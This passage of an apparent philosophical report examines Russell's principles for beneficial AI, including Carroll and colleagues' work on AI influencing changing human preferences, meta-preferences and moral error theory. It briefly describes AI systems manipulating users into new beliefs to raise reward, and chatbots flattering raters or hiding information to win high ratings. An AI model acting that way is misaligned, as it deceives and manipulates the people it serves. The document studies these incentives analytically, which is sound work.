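$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t),$$

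where $s_t$ is the present situation and $a_t$ is the AI's action. An action can therefore be good by the standards of one state of mind and bad by those of another.

In the main example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob would score being shown them at −100 before he converts and +100 afterwards. If doing nothing is worth 0 and the AI scores each step by the preferences Bob has at the time, showing him conspiracy theories for three steps is worth $-100 + 100 + 100 = +100$, so the AI converts him. Carroll and colleagues also proved a more general result for simple cases with two states of mind, where the person can't return to the first after moving to the second. If the person's long-run average score is higher after the change than it could be without it, an AI that scores each step this way and plans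 far enough ahead will bring about the change.

They then compared eight objectives that a designer might give an AI instead:

| Objective | Whose preferences score the AI's actions | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Rewards any influence that ends in approval |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in early preferences and make the later person miserable |
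| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve on this; can still push them in bad directions |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the AI may not alter how they develop | Often leaves the AI little to do |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Makes the AI less capable and can still reward clickbait |
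| Privileged reward | Those that designers judge to be correct | Requires a moral judgment |
| ParetoUD | All those the person could come to have, none of which may rate the AI worse than inaction | Often permits only inaction |

An AI that scores everything by a person's initial preferences gains nothing by making that person easier to please, but it can still push them into a life they hate. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with an example from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An AI that served his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though by then he would score every step at −10.

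They also compare the standard way of training chatbots with human feedback to the final-reward objective, because raters judge a response after they have read it. A chatbot can then get high ratings by flattering raters or hiding information, and people have already seen chatbots flatter.

All eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be of much use. Uncertainty about preferences did not cause this problem, because Carroll and colleagues assumed that the AI already knew every preference the person might come to have and how each would arise. Russell's second principle, that the machine starts out uncertain about human preferences, therefore seems unlikely to solve it.

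They also point out that the same numbers can describe a case where the influence seems desirable. Suppose the AI gives Bob piano lessons instead of conspiracy theories. He hates the lessons at first (−100) and later loves them (+100). Many people would want the AI to go ahead. The mathematics is the same whether the AI is educating Bob or manipulating him, just as the off-switch proof is the same whether Harriet wants a hotel room or Tom's humiliation.

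More recent work has reached similar conclusions. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers how to align AI with people whose moral judgments shift over time. Developers should ideally follow a change that reflects better-formed views, but might ignore one that occurs because a person has stopped weighing all the information, so they need to know why people changed their minds. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes the more basic objection that satisfying people's expressed preferences does not show that an AI has respected their agency, since it may have got them to comply by shaping what they want.

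### Preferences about preferences

Russell's proposed solution is for machines to learn people's meta-preferences, or preferences about how their own preferences may change (p. 243). Any useful robot will affect people's preferences, but most people would accept some ways of changing, such as traveling, hearing a range of moral views or thinking alone for a while. Russell calls these processes "preference-neutral" because people don't expect them to push their preferences in a particular direction, though he admits that some would strongly disagree.

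This is probably the best answer for someone who wants to keep preferences as the standard. Most of the farm's customers would presumably object to a campaign designed to stop them caring about hens, so a robot that respected their meta-preferences wouldn't run it. But meta-preferences can change too, and the robot could start by persuading the customers that such campaigns are harmless. Some people also have meta-preferences that seem bad for them. A woman who grew up in a closed sect may sincerely object to travel and debate. A robot that respects her objection leaves her under the sect's influence, and designers who make it do otherwise are relying on something other than her preferences.

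Russell also considers deliberate "preference engineering", meaning reforms to make people more altruistic and less sadistic, proud and envious (p. 245). He finds this tempting but urges "extreme caution". A robot could make Harriet, the sadistic owner, kinder instead of ignoring her cruelty, but it could also turn Tom into someone who doesn't mind humiliation. If both changes would satisfy the same number of preferences to the same degree, a machine that maximizes satisfaction will make whichever change is easier, even though most people would think that Harriet is the one who ought to change.

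Someone who only defines "beneficial" can say that a machine benefits Bob as he is on Monday and harms Bob as he will be on Friday. This is no more contradictory than saying that it benefits Harriet and harms Tom, but it doesn't tell anyone which machine to build. A preference utilitarian who adds up satisfaction at every moment ends up with the real-time objective, which rewards manipulation. She could follow Harsanyi and count only the preferences people would have if they were calm and well informed, but this would still include the preferences of people who calmly don't care about caged hens even though they know all the facts.

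The design policy handles changing preferences best. The people who adopt it now don't want machines to manipulate them, so they can forbid the kinds of influence they object to and revise those rules as they learn more. They can do this without a complete theory of how to serve someone whose preferences change. Carroll and colleagues point out that people usually help one another in acceptable ways without such a theory, and they hope that AI assistants can too. But an assistant that aims to be acceptable isn't maximizing the realization of human preferences, so developers who took this approach would have to weaken the first principle.

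When Russell discusses improving people's preferences, he puts "better" in quotation marks (pp. 243–244). He evidently doesn't want to claim that some preferences are better than others. Yet he treats a sadist's preferences differently from everyone else's, and he doesn't want machines to make people content in whatever way is easiest.

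## What becomes of the principles if nothing is objectively valuable

Russell's reluctance to call some preferences better than others would make sense if nothing were really better than anything else. This is roughly the view of moral error theorists, who hold that moral claims purport to state objective truths but that no such truths exist. Atheists take a similar view of claims about God's commands. If there is no God, "God forbids gambling" and "God permits gambling" are both untrue.

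The best-known source for error theory is a 1977 book by the philosopher J. L. Mackie, reissued as *Ethics* (1990), which opens with the words "There are no objective values." As Lossau points out in *Mackie and the Meaning of Moral Terms*, Mackie never says without qualification that nobody can make a true moral statement. *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist* (Berker 2019) argues that the usual label doesn't fit him at all. The dispute is possible because error theory combines the claim that the world contains no objective values with the claim that moral words commit people to such values. Someone who accepts only the first claim can still use moral words to say true things, by meaning something more modest.

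The philosopher Richard Joyce explains the claim about words in *Error theory and motivation*, the first chapter of *The Myth of Morality* (2001), by comparing morality to phlogiston. Chemists once believed that burning things release a substance called phlogiston. Applying the word to something else wouldn't make them right, because they would not have called anything else phlogiston. Physicists did keep the word "simultaneous" after Einstein showed that people were wrong to assume two events are simultaneous for everyone or for no one. Error theorists think that "wrong" is like "phlogiston", and that anyone who stops treating wrongness as objective is no longer talking about morality. Finlay (2023) disputes that morality is absolute in this way. He also warns that "objective" and "absolute" are too vague for philosophers to use without defining them. In what follows, an objective value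 is one that would give people a reason to act whatever they wanted.

### Disagreement and queerness

Mackie's argument from disagreement starts from the fact that moral codes differ between societies and periods. Scientists disagree too, but usually because they lack evidence, whereas moral disagreements seem to come from different ways of life. Mackie thought, for example, that people approve of monogamy because they live in monogamous societies, not the other way round. If so, people's moral beliefs are not imperfect perceptions of objective values.

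One reply to the argument from moral disagreement is that societies agree on very general principles and apply them in different circumstances. Mackie thought this reply only partly succeeded, because people often judge an act wrong without deriving that judgment from any principle. But even widespread disagreement is weak evidence against moral truth, since people can disagree for centuries about a question that has an answer. Gabriel instead used moral disagreement to argue that developers need a fair procedure for choosing principles, which doesn't depend on whether any of the competing moral views is true.

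Mackie's argument from queerness is more important. He thought objective values would be unlike anything else in the universe. Suppose Robbie records every ordinary fact about forwarding Tom's embarrassing message, including who laughed, how fast Tom's heart beat and what happened in everyone's brain. None of these facts seems to give Harriet a reason to stop if she enjoys it all and doesn't care about Tom. An objective value would have to provide such a reason. People would also need a special way of detecting it and an explanation of how it is connected to the ordinary facts. We say the act was wrong *because* it was cruel, but it is unclear what "because" means here.

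Realists, who believe in objective moral truths, often reply that this argument would rule out too much. The claim that someone ought to believe what the evidence supports, whether they want to or not, seems equally queer. If no such claims are true, nobody has a reason to believe error theory. Other realists identify moral facts with natural ones, much as scientists identified water with H₂O.

Joyce has since made new arguments for error theory. According to *Some Concerns about Richard Joyce's Morality* (2025), they are that moral facts don't fit a naturalistic picture of the world, that moral intuitions are unreliable, and that moral facts require a kind of responsibility nobody has. The paper rejects all three, partly because some moral facts don't seem to require responsibility. *How to Argue for the Error Theory* reports that Joyce now faults both Mackie and his own earlier work for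 relying on one or two master arguments, but finds that Joyce's criticism of naturalist realism is closer to Mackie's than he admits. Error theory is therefore a serious position but far from established.

### Other ways to do without objective values

Error theory is only one alternative to realism. Joyce (2007), in *Moral anti-realism*, distinguishes it from two others, which this report calls expressivism and subjectivism. They differ about what someone is doing when she says that it was wrong to forward Tom's message:

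| View | What she is doing | Whether her claim can be true |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | Stating a fact that doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes | Yes |
| Expressivism | Voicing disapproval | Not by matching a moral fact |
| Subjectivism | Stating a fact that depends on people's attitudes | Yes, if people have the relevant attitudes |
| Error theory | Trying to state a fact of the realist's kind | No, because there are no such facts |

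Subjectivism differs from Russell's first principle, though the two sound alike. A subjectivist says that people's attitudes make things valuable, which doesn't imply that the right act is the one that satisfies the most preferences. If people's attitudes favor keeping promises even when breaking them would satisfy more preferences, a subjectivist should conclude that keeping promises is valuable. A preference utilitarian can also be a realist, who thinks that satisfying preferences would be good whatever anyone thought of it.

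### Russell's silence

Russell does not choose among these views in the parts of *Human Compatible* where he introduces the principles (pp. 171–181) or discusses moral philosophy and human preferences (pp. 211–240). Some of his remarks suggest skepticism. He refers to machines solving dilemmas "the wrong way (whatever that is)" (p. 178). He also doubts that one can assign probabilities to moral theories as one does to tomorrow's weather, and asks, "What's the probability that Thanos is exactly right?" (p. 226). Thanos is a film villain who wipes out half the population to make the rest happier. But a realist could have the same doubts, because she might think that there is a true moral theory and that nobody knows how to measure the evidence for it.

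On p. 175, Russell says that a human will switch a machine off if it is doing something wrong, which he explains as "doing something contrary to human preferences". He is probably describing an error relative to the machine's objective, as one might say that a satnav took a wrong turn, though this could be a subjectivist account of wrongness. In the reply to Gardels, where he seems most like a moralist, he puts "we'd say" before the claim that your right to life trumps someone's religious belief, and a realist, an expressivist and a subjectivist could all say that.

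We can't infer Russell's metaethics from his refusal to install his own values in machines either. Suppose an engineer is a moral realist who believes that eating meat is objectively wrong, but also that people have a right to make their own moral decisions. She builds robots that cook steak for anyone who asks. A second engineer is an error theorist, who believes that nothing is right or wrong. She dislikes the smell of meat and builds robots that refuse to cook it. She imposes her taste on everybody, but she makes no moral mistake on her own view, which implies that "It is wrong to impose your values on others" is as untrue as any other moral claim. People who reject moral truth out of respect for other cultures often overlook this implication.

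Russell therefore needs another reason for his restraint. He gives one on p. 178, where he says that getting values exactly right is very difficult and getting them wrong could be catastrophic. This is a reason for caution whether or not values are objective.

### "Beneficial" as a standard

Error theory barely affects the definition of a beneficial machine. Mackie accepted that people make true evaluations by agreed standards, as when they grade apples or award prizes at sheepdog trials. A judge can truthfully say that one dog did better than another, even if no objective value requires anyone to care about herding sheep. Someone can likewise truthfully say that Robbie is beneficial to Harriet in Russell's sense, because the claim is about Harriet's objectives and the likely effects of Robbie's actions, and an error theorist can accept facts about both.

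The mathematics of an assistance game does not depend on objective values either. Mackie discusses a thought experiment by the philosopher R. M. Hare, who imagined two worlds, one with objective values and one without, where people care about the same things and behave in the same way. Hare saw no real difference between them. Mackie replied that in the world with objective values "there is something that backs up and validates" some of people's concern. But an assistance game would be the same in both worlds, because Robbie's payoff depends on $\theta$, the parameter that encodes what Harriet wants, and the game has no term for whether anything validates her wants.

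The word "expected" in Russell's definition may cause trouble, though. If it means what people *ought* to expect, given their evidence, the definition contains a claim about reasons for belief, and some error theorists think that all such claims are false. If they are right, no machine would be beneficial by this definition. The easiest fix is to read "expected" as a mathematical expectation calculated from a stated probability distribution, as it is in an assistance game.

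### Whether means-end reasons survive

The design policy has a good chance of surviving, because the argument for it appeals to what people want. It needs the kind of "should" that philosophers call hypothetical, which depends on a person's desires. *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston 1989) uses an example from the philosopher Philippa Foot. A man who is trying to get home should take the noon train, but this is no longer true if he decides to stay where he is. If he is cruel, however, we still say that he should not have been, even if kindness would have served none of his desires. Philosophers call this second "should" categorical.

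Error theorists reject categorical reasons but disagree about hypothetical ones. Joyce accepts them, arguing in his 2001 book that what people have reason to do depends on what they want. Having concluded that moral claims are untrue, he asks what we should do with moral language and answers by comparing how well the options would satisfy our preferences, broadly understood. He recommends keeping morality as a useful fiction. Someone could defend Russell's principles to developers in the same way, without any fiction. Developers who want machines that help them and stay under control have a reason to build machines like Robbie.

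*The tale of a moderate normative skeptic* presents Joyce's moderation as a weakness. If means-end reasons are real, people can use them to construct something close to morality, and it may be better to revise morality than to reject it. In the town of robot owners, for example, people have selfish reasons to require considerate robots, and the resulting law would look a lot like a moral rule against harming one's neighbors. But it would protect only those whom enough people wanted to protect.

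Jonas Olson, in *Moral Error Theory* (2014), allows means-end reasons only in a reduced sense. On his view, the claim that a man has a reason to catch the noon train can be true only if it means that the train will get him home, where he wants to be, and not that some further fact counts in favor of catching it. Applied to Russell's proposal, this would mean that "We should build machines like Robbie" adds nothing to "Machines like Robbie will get us what we want." Developers would lose nothing they need, since they can test the second sentence and act on it.

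Bart Streumer goes further in *Unbelievable Errors* (2017), arguing that all normative judgments are false, including judgments about reasons for action and belief. He also argues that nobody can fully believe this. His theory implies that there is no reason to believe it, and anyone who understands the theory well enough knows this. But we can't fully believe something while fully believing that there is no reason to believe it. He doesn't take this as evidence that the theory is false. If he is right, "We should build machines like Robbie" is false. It is still false with "if we want to stay in control" added, unless the sentence is meant only as a prediction.

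The prediction is still useful. A developer who wants to avoid a catastrophe and expects Robbie's design to avoid one will probably build Robbie, without first concluding that she has a reason to. The three philosophers differ mainly about a developer who has the same aim and expectation but builds something reckless anyway. Joyce can say that this developer acted against her reasons. Olson and Streumer can say that she is unlikely to get what she wants, but not that she has failed to respond to a further fact about what she ought to do.

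The core of the policy survives under all three, at least as a prediction for people who share its aim. The premises Russell needed beyond people's self-interest are less likely to survive. He needed a reason to count the villagers downriver when the townspeople don't care about them, and a reason to ignore the sadist's preferences when the sadist's side is larger. If these premises state categorical reasons, error theorists will reject them and hold that a company that sells loyal robots and cares about nobody downriver is making no mistake.

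### What happens to preference utilitarianism

Preference utilitarianism does not survive as a moral truth, because according to error theory no act is right in the sense it intends.

Error theory doesn't help Russell's moral critics much, because it implies that their claims are untrue too. It would not be true that killing the hospital visitor for his organs would wrong him, as the deontologist claims, or that developers ought to reject the preferences of Adam, the narcissist, as Chang claims. Critics who use error theory against the first principle therefore have to give up most of the counterexamples in which satisfying preferences seems wrong. They can still dislike the results and try to prevent them.

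Error theory gives no more support to satisfying everyone's preferences equally than to satisfying only Dr. Evil's, because if nothing is valuable, then neither is getting what one wants. This undermines the argument people sometimes make that since nothing is really good, we may as well satisfy preferences. Many people would prefer that everyone's preferences count equally, which can explain why they would vote for such a policy but doesn't make it correct.

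Someone who is unsure about error theory may be able to set it aside. Suppose she gives it probability $q$, and $V(a)$ is the moral value of an act $a$ if error theory is false. If she scores every act at 0 in case error theory is true, the expected moral value of $a$ is

$$q \cdot 0 + (1-q)\,V(a).$$

As long as $q$ is less than 1, this ranks acts in the same order as $V(a)$, so she can reason as if error theory were false. But the calculation assumes that every act has a value of 0 if error theory is true, while error theorists say that acts have no moral value at all, not even 0. The claim that she ought to maximize expected moral value is also normative, and Russell doubts that probabilities for moral theories make sense. The calculation does explain why a person who is 90 percent sure that nothing matters might still be careful about what she builds.

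### Harsanyi's hypothetical imperatives

Harsanyi tried to keep a morality based on preferences without relying on categorical reasons. In "Ethics in Terms of Hypothetical Imperatives" (1958), he argued that moral rules are conditional in the same way as advice about trains. They have roughly this form: if you want to do what an impartial and sympathetic observer would recommend, follow this rule. The observer is impartial because he doesn't tailor his judgments to his own position, and sympathetic because he judges what happens to people by their own wants and preferences.

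An error theorist can accept such a conditional, at least as a statement about what the observer would recommend. We can then use Harsanyi's theorem about adding up utilities to work out what the observer would recommend if he met its premises, which involves nothing queer. Preference utilitarianism becomes expert advice for people with a certain aim. This version fits Russell's three principles fairly well, because he offers them mainly as advice to developers who want to build beneficial machines.

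But Harriet may not want to do what the observer recommends. When the man in Foot's example no longer wants to go home, we stop telling him to catch the train. If moral rules work the same way, we have to stop telling Harriet not to humiliate Tom once we learn that she doesn't care what an impartial observer thinks. The conditional remains true, but it gives her no reason to stop. Most people think that moral rules apply to her anyway, and error theorists hold that this assumption is what makes morality an error.

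Foot accepted much of this consequence. In *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives*, she challenged the widely held view, which goes back to Kant, that moral judgments cannot be hypothetical. She pointed out that a "should" can apply to people whatever they want without making it irrational for them to ignore it. Etiquette requires people to answer a third-person letter in the third person, and someone who doesn't care about etiquette still breaks its rule, but nobody thinks him irrational. Foot thought that morality might be similar, and that people who fight for justice could be volunteers who do so because they care about it, even if rationality doesn't require it.

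Even if nothing is objectively valuable, developers could adopt Russell's principles and might write them into an industry code. A company that sold robots loyal only to their owners would then break the code whether or not it cared about the rules, just as a rude person breaks the rules of etiquette. The code would need penalties to have much effect on a company that didn't care.

Another difficulty is that one can write conditionals for other observers that are just as true as Harsanyi's. One is "If you want to do what an observer who never approves of lying would recommend, don't lie to a dying patient." Another is "If you want to do what an observer who favors your family would recommend, give your money to your children." Harsanyi gave reasons for preferring his observer, but they will persuade only people who already want morality to be impartial and sympathetic.

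### Lewis's dispositional theory

The American philosopher David Lewis took a different approach in his contribution to the 1989 symposium, reprinted as *Dispositional theories of value* (1999). He defined a value, roughly, as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. This makes facts about value a kind of psychological fact, so we can accept them without believing in anything beyond what we already do.

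*What Would Lewis Do?* (Nolan, 2021) explains that, for Lewis, to value something is to desire to desire it. A smoker may badly want a cigarette and wish she didn't, in which case she desires it without valuing it. Lewis's ideal conditions are those in which a person vividly and fully imagines what the thing would be like.

Russell's film test is similar, but Russell asks which life the viewer prefers, while Lewis would ask which one she wants to prefer. The difference matters for the wife in Sen's example, whose husband has dominated her for years. After watching both films, she might still prefer her current life but wish she wanted more. On Lewis's theory, the freer life could then be a value for her. If domination has also shaped her second-order desires, the theory doesn't help.

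Lewis's theory also gives no particular support to preference utilitarianism, which Lewis himself rejected. He called universalistic ethics "a betrayal of our particular affections", and Nolan interprets two of his letters from 1991 as saying that people should mainly pursue values in their own lives. For example, Harriet, who wants to be a loyal friend, would not want Robbie to make her betray Tom, even if that would prevent two betrayals elsewhere and so leave more loyalty in the world.

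The most serious objection is that people may not converge. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, asks what we should say if people's dispositions turn out to differ. Suppose Alice and Bob both imagine an equal society and a richer unequal one as fully as anyone could. Alice wants to want equality, and Bob wants to want wealth. Lewis allowed that the "we" in his definition may cover fewer people when dispositions differ, and in the extreme case only the speaker. Alice can then truly say that equality is a value, and Bob can truly say that it isn't, without contradicting each other. A machine that serves both still needs a rule for combining their values, which Lewis's definition doesn't provide.

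People's dispositions could also have been different. Lewis denied that different things would then have been values, but admitted that his theory comes "too close for comfort" to implying that they would. One way to avoid the implication is to let "we" refer to people as they actually are now. The farm robot's publicity campaign would then stop its customers from valuing the hens' welfare without changing what is valuable. But after the campaign, those customers would use "we" to refer to themselves as they then were, and could truthfully say that hens' welfare was not a value.

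A dispositional theory can lead back to error theory. In the symposium, Michael Smith noted that someone could accept a dispositional analysis of what moral claims mean and still deny that any of them are true. None would be true if moral claims required everyone to converge and people didn't. Joyce argues that theories like Lewis's save only something that resembles morality, though a close resemblance may be enough for a designer of machines.

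### The realist's complaint

Realists have a more direct objection to the first principle. If there are moral truths and people are badly wrong about them, a machine that gives people what they prefer will act on their mistakes. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, think that a machine aligned with human preferences might as easily cause a catastrophe as avert one, given how badly people have behaved. They allow that this catastrophe might be no worse than the ones people already cause by acting on their own values. But a capable machine could act on the same values much more effectively.

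The first principle does offer some protection. In a slave-owning society, it would require a machine to count the preferences of enslaved people as much as those of their owners, whatever the owners thought. It offers much less to animals, whose own preferences don't count.

Dale and Saad focus on evolutionary debunking arguments, which they explain with an example based on Joyce. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learn that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. Your belief might still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. Debunkers argue that natural selection shaped our values in a similar way, by favoring those that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, and that there is no reason to think those values matched the moral truth.

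A debunking argument can target some values or all of them. According to one that Dale and Saad discuss, people give animals' interests little weight because of the same tribal tendencies that make them favor their own group. If this argument succeeds, the customers who care little about caged hens are like the person who took the pill, and the robot that keeps the cages is acting on attitudes that nobody has reason to trust.

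An argument against all values is less useful to a realist, because it also debunks whatever she would replace them with. Dale and Saad say that on the most ambitious version of their argument, we couldn't even make a reasonable guess at the correct values. Telling a machine to follow the true moral theory, whatever it is, wouldn't avoid the problem, since the argument would also debunk the judgment that machines should follow it. The realist therefore needs a limited argument that undermines some of our preferences but leaves enough moral knowledge to correct them.

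Dale and Saad show that evidence about how a moral belief evolved can count against it even on theories like Lewis's, which don't require our values to match anything independent of us. Suppose that moral facts are whatever people would accept after reflecting with full information, and that someone believes wasting food is always wrong. If she would drop this belief on learning how it evolved, then evidence about its evolution is evidence that it is false, even though its truth depends on her own attitudes.

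Error theorists can dismiss the complaint as it stands, because a machine can't serve moral error if there is no moral truth to be wrong about. They would still have to explain why this should satisfy people who object to the cages.

### People who want to do what is right

Russell could reply that many people want to do what is right, and that his machines will take this into account along with their other preferences. Dale and Saad agree that people may prefer to take debunking arguments into account, or to follow the best evidence or expert judgment, and that a machine aligned with their preferences would then have to do the same.

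The hen farm can show how this might work. The barn would cost the customers 300 and bring them only 200, so the robot kept the cages. Now suppose there are 500 customers, and each has a further preference, worth 1, that the farm should not do anything seriously wrong, whatever turns out to be wrong. If the robot gives probability $p$ to the claim that the cages are seriously wrong, it builds the barn when

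$$200 + 500p > 300,$$

which means when $p$ is above 0.2. The robot's actions now depend partly on the moral evidence, although its only objective is still to satisfy human preferences.

The reply fails if people don't care enough about avoiding wrongdoing. If each customer's preference for avoiding it is worth only 0.1, these preferences add at most 50 in total, and the robot keeps the cages even if it is certain that using them is wrong. In the calculation, doing right is just one of the things people want, and enough cheap eggs can outweigh it. A realist thinks customers have a duty to the hens however much they enjoy eggs.

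It also fails if "right" means "right according to my present views". A man who wants to obey the customs of his village may not want to find out whether they are correct. Satisfying his preference would reinforce any mistake in those customs.

Even people who want the truth may not get it. Their behavior can show a machine that they want to do right, but it is poor evidence of what is right if evolution has distorted their moral judgments. The machine would have to evaluate moral arguments itself, and it could be fooled. If each customer's preference for avoiding wrongdoing were worth 100, any argument that raised $p$ above 0.002 would lead the robot to build the barn. A barn is harmless, but a bad argument might just as easily persuade the robot to do something drastic. Dale and Saad therefore recommend that machines err toward changing their values too little in response to debunking arguments,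 and that people be able to correct them. They think that assistance games face much the same difficulty as other methods. This seems too pessimistic about a robot that merely serves Harriet's preferences, because learning how those preferences evolved doesn't change its payoff, but it is a fair warning about a robot that has to find out what is right on her behalf.

Finally, the reply fails if error theory is true. The robot could no more satisfy people's preference to do what is right than it could satisfy a preference to please a god who doesn't exist, so $p$ would be 0 and the cages would stay. Russell's film test couldn't reveal this, because a film of a world where caging hens is objectively wrong would look the same as a film of a world where nothing is. The robot would have to ask the customers what they would want if nothing were right or wrong. Some would probably settle for cheaper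 eggs. Others would still want the hens out of their cages, and the robot could act on that preference whether or not caging hens was objectively wrong.
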